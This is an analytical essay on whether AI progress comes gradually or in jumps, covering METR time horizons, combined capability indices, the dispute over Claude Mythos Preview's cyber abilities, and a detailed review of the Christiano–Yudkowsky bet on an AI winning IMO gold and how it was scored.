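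METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, cannot currently distinguish a large jump from steady growth above 16 hours, because METR calls measurements beyond that point unreliable with its present tasks. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March, at "at least 16 hours". If the horizon doubles every four months, as several recent estimates suggest, the trend predicts 14 hours one month after Opus 4.6 and 17 hours after two. A true horizon of 17 hours for Mythos Preview would therefore have been on trend, and one of 100 hours would have been about ten months early, but METR would have reported the same lower bound in both cases.

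Release timing can also create steps even when the rate of progress is constant. Christiano expected the usefulness of coding models to rise smoothly, with the size of each step set by "arbitrary decisions about when to release something". At 15 points a year on the Epoch index, a company that releases a model every three months produces steps of just under 4 points. If it keeps its work private for a year, outsiders see a single 15-point step. Christiano thought large private projects were the main reason AI results still seemed to appear suddenly, and that this was becoming less common.

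### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In May 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well above its trend for cyber abilities. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, said Mythos was close to the trend on the Epoch index.

Both can be right, because any measure that combines many abilities dilutes a jump in one of them. Suppose an index were a plain average of 20 fields, each rising by 15 points a year. If one field suddenly gained two extra years of progress, the index would rise by only an extra 1.5 points, or about five weeks of progress. Epoch's method is more complicated than a plain average, but it would also dilute such a jump. Yudkowsky made this argument about world output, which he called one of the smoothest measures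 because it is the sum of so many things.

The history of technology suggests the same pattern. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 jumps in trends that tracked a particular feature of a product, and 0.7 in all others. So a gradualist can expect jumps in single abilities and a smooth index, and has little reason to doubt their view because of Mythos. But a single ability may be dangerous on its own. A model that could break into almost any computer would matter a great deal even if its average score were ordinary.

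Mythos and GPT-5.5, which came from rival companies, both rose above the trend in cyber capabilities within a short time. This is more like a faster pace across the industry than a secret known to one company, and so it resembles the changes of rate that Grace found alongside jumps. If later models stay on a steeper line, the earlier trend was out of date, but if they fall back towards the old line, these two models were a one-off.

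Newer releases haven't made this easier to judge. Artificial Analysis, which publishes another combined index, scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 in September 2026, up from 53 for the leaders earlier that month. That may be a jump, but Artificial Analysis had switched to a new version of its index on 7 September, so there were hardly any earlier scores from which to estimate a trend.

### How large a jump would surprise a gradualist

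Christiano gives his clearest answer in Yudkowsky and Christiano, where he says he is surprised when research produces something worth much more than it cost. He wouldn't be surprised by a return of ten times the cost in a case somebody had picked because it worked well, but he would be surprised by a return of a hundred times.

He gave no such figure for abilities, though he expects smaller jumps than AlphaGo's now that the field is crowded. A two-year jump on the Epoch index would be a single model scoring about 30 points above the previous best. No release has come near that, and the whole rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5, over more than two years, was 24 points. The gradual view has therefore done well on the broadest measure available.

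Ryan Greenblatt gives a 10% chance of a jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress, and nobody else in this debate has put a number on something similar. If a hypothetical person who expected a fast takeoff gave it 30%, seeing such a jump would favour that person's estimate by 3 to 1, and never seeing one would favour Greenblatt's by about 1.3 to 1.

In 2021, Yudkowsky predicted "various jumps" in the ability of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, over the following years. Later in the same conversation, he suggested that Christiano should win if Codex's income followed a smooth exponential, and that he himself should win if it looked jumpier. He asked how they could quantify that, but they didn't find an answer.

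After the conversation was published, Christiano came close to a simple rule for judging whether growth is smooth. He called growth in machine translation smooth if most of the total increase, counted in doublings, comes in years when the market less than triples. The same rule would have worked for coding tools. He guessed that Codex's revenue would start below $10 million and double every year, which gives at most about $300 million by 2026. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its coding agent alone was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. If a rival product can stand in for Codex, Christiano badly underestimated the growth of AI coding tools, and a simple rule agreed in 2021 might have settled the question in Yudkowsky's favor. But Yudkowsky's expectations ranged from stagnation to a massive leap, so he can claim only a little credit for the result.

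Byrnes predicts a leap, but it would carry the new kind of AI he expects past human level, so it would give almost no early warning. He expects no comparable leap from language models, so a smooth Epoch index isn't evidence against his view. Among people who expect a fast takeoff, only Yudkowsky attached both a date and a probability to an early surprise, in his forecast about the mathematics olympiad.

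## The mathematics olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano each gave a probability that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. This is the only test of their competing views that has been settled. IMO contestants attempt six problems, worth seven points each, over two days, with four and a half hours each day. The threshold for a gold medal changes from year to year, and about a tenth of the contestants reached it in 2025.

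### How the forecasts arose

In November 2021, Yudkowsky said he might expect more than Christiano did from programs that prove theorems, in the form of amazing demonstrations rather than useful or profitable products. Christiano thought an AI gold medal was significantly more than five years away. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised at all to see one in 2024, and Christiano gave that about a 1% chance. Christiano soon raised his estimate to 2%, and put the chance of one by the end of 2025 at less than 4%.

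Another participant pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus put the probability at about 8% for 2025. Yudkowsky replied that his was at least 16%. He later said he had doubled a forecast that struck him as absurd, so the figure didn't come from a detailed model of theorem proving.

Christiano had been to the olympiad in 2008, and he now looked through some recent exam papers. He found that he had significantly underestimated how often four correct answers out of six are enough for gold. In some years, such as 2012 and 2015, several problems also looked solvable by mechanical methods. He raised his forecast to 8% without having learned anything new about AI.

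### The terms and the scoring

Christiano published the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Only reputation was at stake.

| Event in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| An AI built before that year's olympiad wins gold under the contest's time limits | 8% | 16% |
| Such an AI solves the hardest problem | 4% | No forecast |

The hardest problem usually meant problem 6. Christiano would use problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (problems about counting and arranging things). Silver and bronze medals earned nobody any credit, and Christiano thought either was fairly likely, at perhaps 20%.

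He scored the bet in bits. One bit is a likelihood ratio of 2, so it doubles a person's odds. Two bits multiply the odds by four, and half a bit multiplies them by about 1.4. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

- if an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit
- if no AI wins gold, Christiano gains log₂(0.92/0.84) = 0.13 bits, or about an eighth of a bit

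Someone who trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally beforehand would give Yudkowsky 67% of their trust after a gold medal, and Christiano 52% after four years without one. If Christiano had kept his earlier forecast of 4%, a gold medal would have been 2 bits of evidence for Yudkowsky. Christiano revised that forecast after spending a few hours with old exam papers, which reduced the evidence to 1 bit.

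People were unlikely to learn much from the bet. If Christiano's 8% was right, he could expect to gain 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits of evidence. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, he could expect to gain about 0.05 bits. At that rate, it would take 20 to 25 independent bets of this kind to gain one bit.

A commenter thought that even one bit was too much credit for a gold medal and would have multiplied Yudkowsky's weight by about 1.05 instead of 2. Christiano largely agreed. He said the bet compared the two men's guesses after a few hours of thought, while observers want to compare their models of AI. He moved the advice about doubling Yudkowsky's weight to a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

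### What Christiano said he would conclude

Christiano also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to 40%. It might raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", his term here for a fast one, from 30% to 50%. He would also suspect that he was too confident in his forecasts generally.

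He then listed the limits of a gold medal as evidence. Theorem proving had attracted little money, so success there had little bearing on whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. It also had little economic importance, so it couldn't test whether investors put a lot of money into valuable kinds of AI before a takeoff. Finally, there was almost no earlier trend to extrapolate.

Smooth progress in crowded fields and heavy early investment are among his main reasons for expecting a slow takeoff, so it is surprising that a gold medal would have moved him 20 points towards a fast one. Some of the shift could come from timing, because an early arrival leaves less time for weaker AI to transform the economy. But timing can't explain all of it. Suppose that a gold medal affects his view of takeoff only by raising his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. His probability of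 a fast takeoff then rises from 30% to at most 44%, and it reaches 44% only if every arrival by 2040 brings a fast takeoff. If 60% of the arrivals by 2040 and 20% of the later ones bring a fast takeoff, it rises to 36%.

So Christiano must have thought that a gold medal would also be direct evidence of abruptness. His stated reason was that it would suggest takeoff is limited by "sociological facts and engineering effort" more than by the slow, smooth scaling of machine learning. If a determined team can produce a large advance whenever it chooses a target, abilities can arrive as fast as teams choose targets. This does link the medal to takeoff speed, but the link depends on how the AI wins.

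### The result and the settlement

*AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* reports that Google DeepMind's specialised systems scored 28 out of 42 points in 2024, enough for silver, but took up to three days on some problems. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved the first five of the six problems within the contest's time limits, without the internet or other software. Both models scored 35, exactly the threshold for gold.

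OpenAI asked three former medallists to mark its answers, while the olympiad's own markers graded DeepMind's. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Zvi's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), warned that contestants who would struggle to win bronze might reliably win gold if they had more time, worked together, or submitted only the best of many attempts. He therefore wouldn't comment on results whose methods the companies hadn't disclosed in advance.

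Tao's warning matters for comparing an AI with a student, but much less for the bet. Christiano had posted detailed rules on a prediction market about the bet, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?*. The rules let an AI write many candidate proofs as long as it chose one itself. Christiano would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible, and success by any one company would count. The developers had to finalize the system before they saw the problems.

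These rules also addressed an ambiguity about the deadline. Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano's forecast concerned an AI built before the olympiad. Christiano said he would have given about 10% to a version that let companies attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. Under that version, Yudkowsky would have gained 0.68 bits from a gold medal instead of 1. Since the results came in July, nobody had to settle which wording applied.

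The market paid out to those who had bet on gold, and a commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reported that Christiano had confirmed the result. Yudkowsky had written on Manifold that he expected he and Christiano would work out how the debate had been settled, and hopefully publish an account of it. Neither seems to have published one, so it isn't clear whether Christiano moved from 30% to 50%.

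Christiano had said that he would update somewhat less if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems. Problem 6 in 2025 was combinatorics, which made it the hardest problem under his rule. He had given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and the AI's failure on problem 6 favored that low forecast. Zvi therefore called the overall result "not super clear cut". But the failure is very weak evidence. If Yudkowsky had forecast an 8% chance of a solution, Christiano would have gained only 0.06 bits.

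Christiano came closest to an assessment in his Manifold comment just before the 2025 olympiad. He wrote that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He also named two sources of error that had little to do with AI. People overestimate how hard the tasks in their own field are for machines, and Yudkowsky had naturally picked the question on which Christiano looked most wrong. He thought the first, together with a wish to stay consistent with his earlier statements, had lowered his final estimate.

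### Why it changed few minds

The result had become much less surprising by the time it arrived. Zvi's article reproduces forecasters' median date for an AI gold medal, which moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024. After DeepMind's silver medal, the Manifold market stood at 69%. At that price, Yudkowsky could already expect to gain about 0.65 bits. The price later reached about 85%, then fell to 45% shortly before the olympiad.

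In the discussion of *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), one participant said the headline result "was obviously going to happen" and was no update for anyone paying attention. Others objected, one of them citing the market's price of about 40%. This dispute is about how much people learned in July 2025. Yudkowsky earns his bit for the forecast he made in 2021, even if other people came round to his view before the result.

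Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the olympiad added little to what people already knew about AI's abilities. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. The five problems AI solved were rated from 5 to 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one earlier olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two earlier problems had been rated 50. DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from an American competition, and DeepMind's 2024 system had solved one rated 40. The 2025 olympiad therefore had no problems between those AI could already solve and one far beyond its abilities.

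The ratings are one coach's judgement, as Epoch AI acknowledges, but the argument about the hardest problem AI could solve is convincing. Epoch AI found more progress in reliability, since each model could submit only one answer per problem and made no logical errors in five long proofs. Greg Burnham, who had published his expectations beforehand, said he hadn't expected language models to get this good at proofs so soon.

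None of this makes the 2022 forecast more accurate. If AI already had most of the necessary ability by the spring of 2025, Christiano had underestimated its progress over the previous three years.

A more serious difficulty for the bet is that the forecast depended partly on which problems the committee happened to choose. A former silver medallist who had helped to judge a similar contest pointed this out in 2022. He said a specialised program might have scored 35 points in 2015 without being anywhere near able to do the combinatorics in problem 6. Christiano estimated that a program good only at the more mechanical kinds of problem could win gold in 10% to 20% of years. Over four attempts, such a program would have a 34% to 59% chance of getting at least one set of problems on which it could win gold.

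The result also fits smooth progress well. Zvi quotes a mathematician who observed that AI was solving problems that take about an hour and a half just when one would expect from METR's graph of task lengths. On that measure, the gold medal came sooner than Christiano expected but not more suddenly. Someone who thinks AI advances steadily, but faster than Christiano thought in 2022, would have predicted it as confidently as Yudkowsky.

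How the models won is also ambiguous evidence. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, three people at OpenAI reached the result in two months. This looks like the engineering effort that Christiano thought would point to a fast takeoff. But they used general-purpose training methods, ran the model for longer, and relied on years of heavy spending on language models, which looks more like the scaling he associated with a slow takeoff.

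One commenter on the bet wrote that they had lost track of which models of AI had produced the disagreement. The original dispute was about whether weaker AI would transform the world before stronger AI arrived, but the bet was about whether a program could pass a school mathematics contest by a certain date.

### A better test

A test of takeoff speed should measure the time between two levels of ability, not the date AI reaches one of them. In mathematics, the two men could have forecast how many months would separate AI's first silver medal from its first gold. Either man could have given the same forecast whether he expected both medals early or late. The gap was about twelve months, but neither had given a number, so nobody can say whose view it favours.

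The test should also come from a field with a lot of investment and paying customers, because Christiano's theoretical claims are strongest there. A large set of unseen problems, with difficulty ratings fixed in advance, would reduce the effect of one committee's choices.

How informative a bet is depends on the probabilities as much as the subject. Christiano said he would have preferred a question on which he was closer to 50%. If one person gives an event a one-third chance and the other gives it two-thirds, either outcome gives 1 bit of evidence for one person's view over the other's. The person whose probability is correct can expect a net gain of a third of a bit, as much as from seven or eight olympiad bets.

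Both forecasters should also say beforehand how likely the event is if takeoff is fast and how likely it is if takeoff is slow. Christiano's published update, from 30% to 50% on a gold medal, implies that he thought a gold medal was about 2.3 times as likely if takeoff was fast. With his overall forecast of 8%, that means about 13% in the fast case and 6% in the slow one. Four years without a gold medal would have lowered his probability of a fast takeoff only from 30% to 28%. Yudkowsky never gave the corresponding numbers, so even a clear win for him doesn't show how much his view of takeoff depended on the result.
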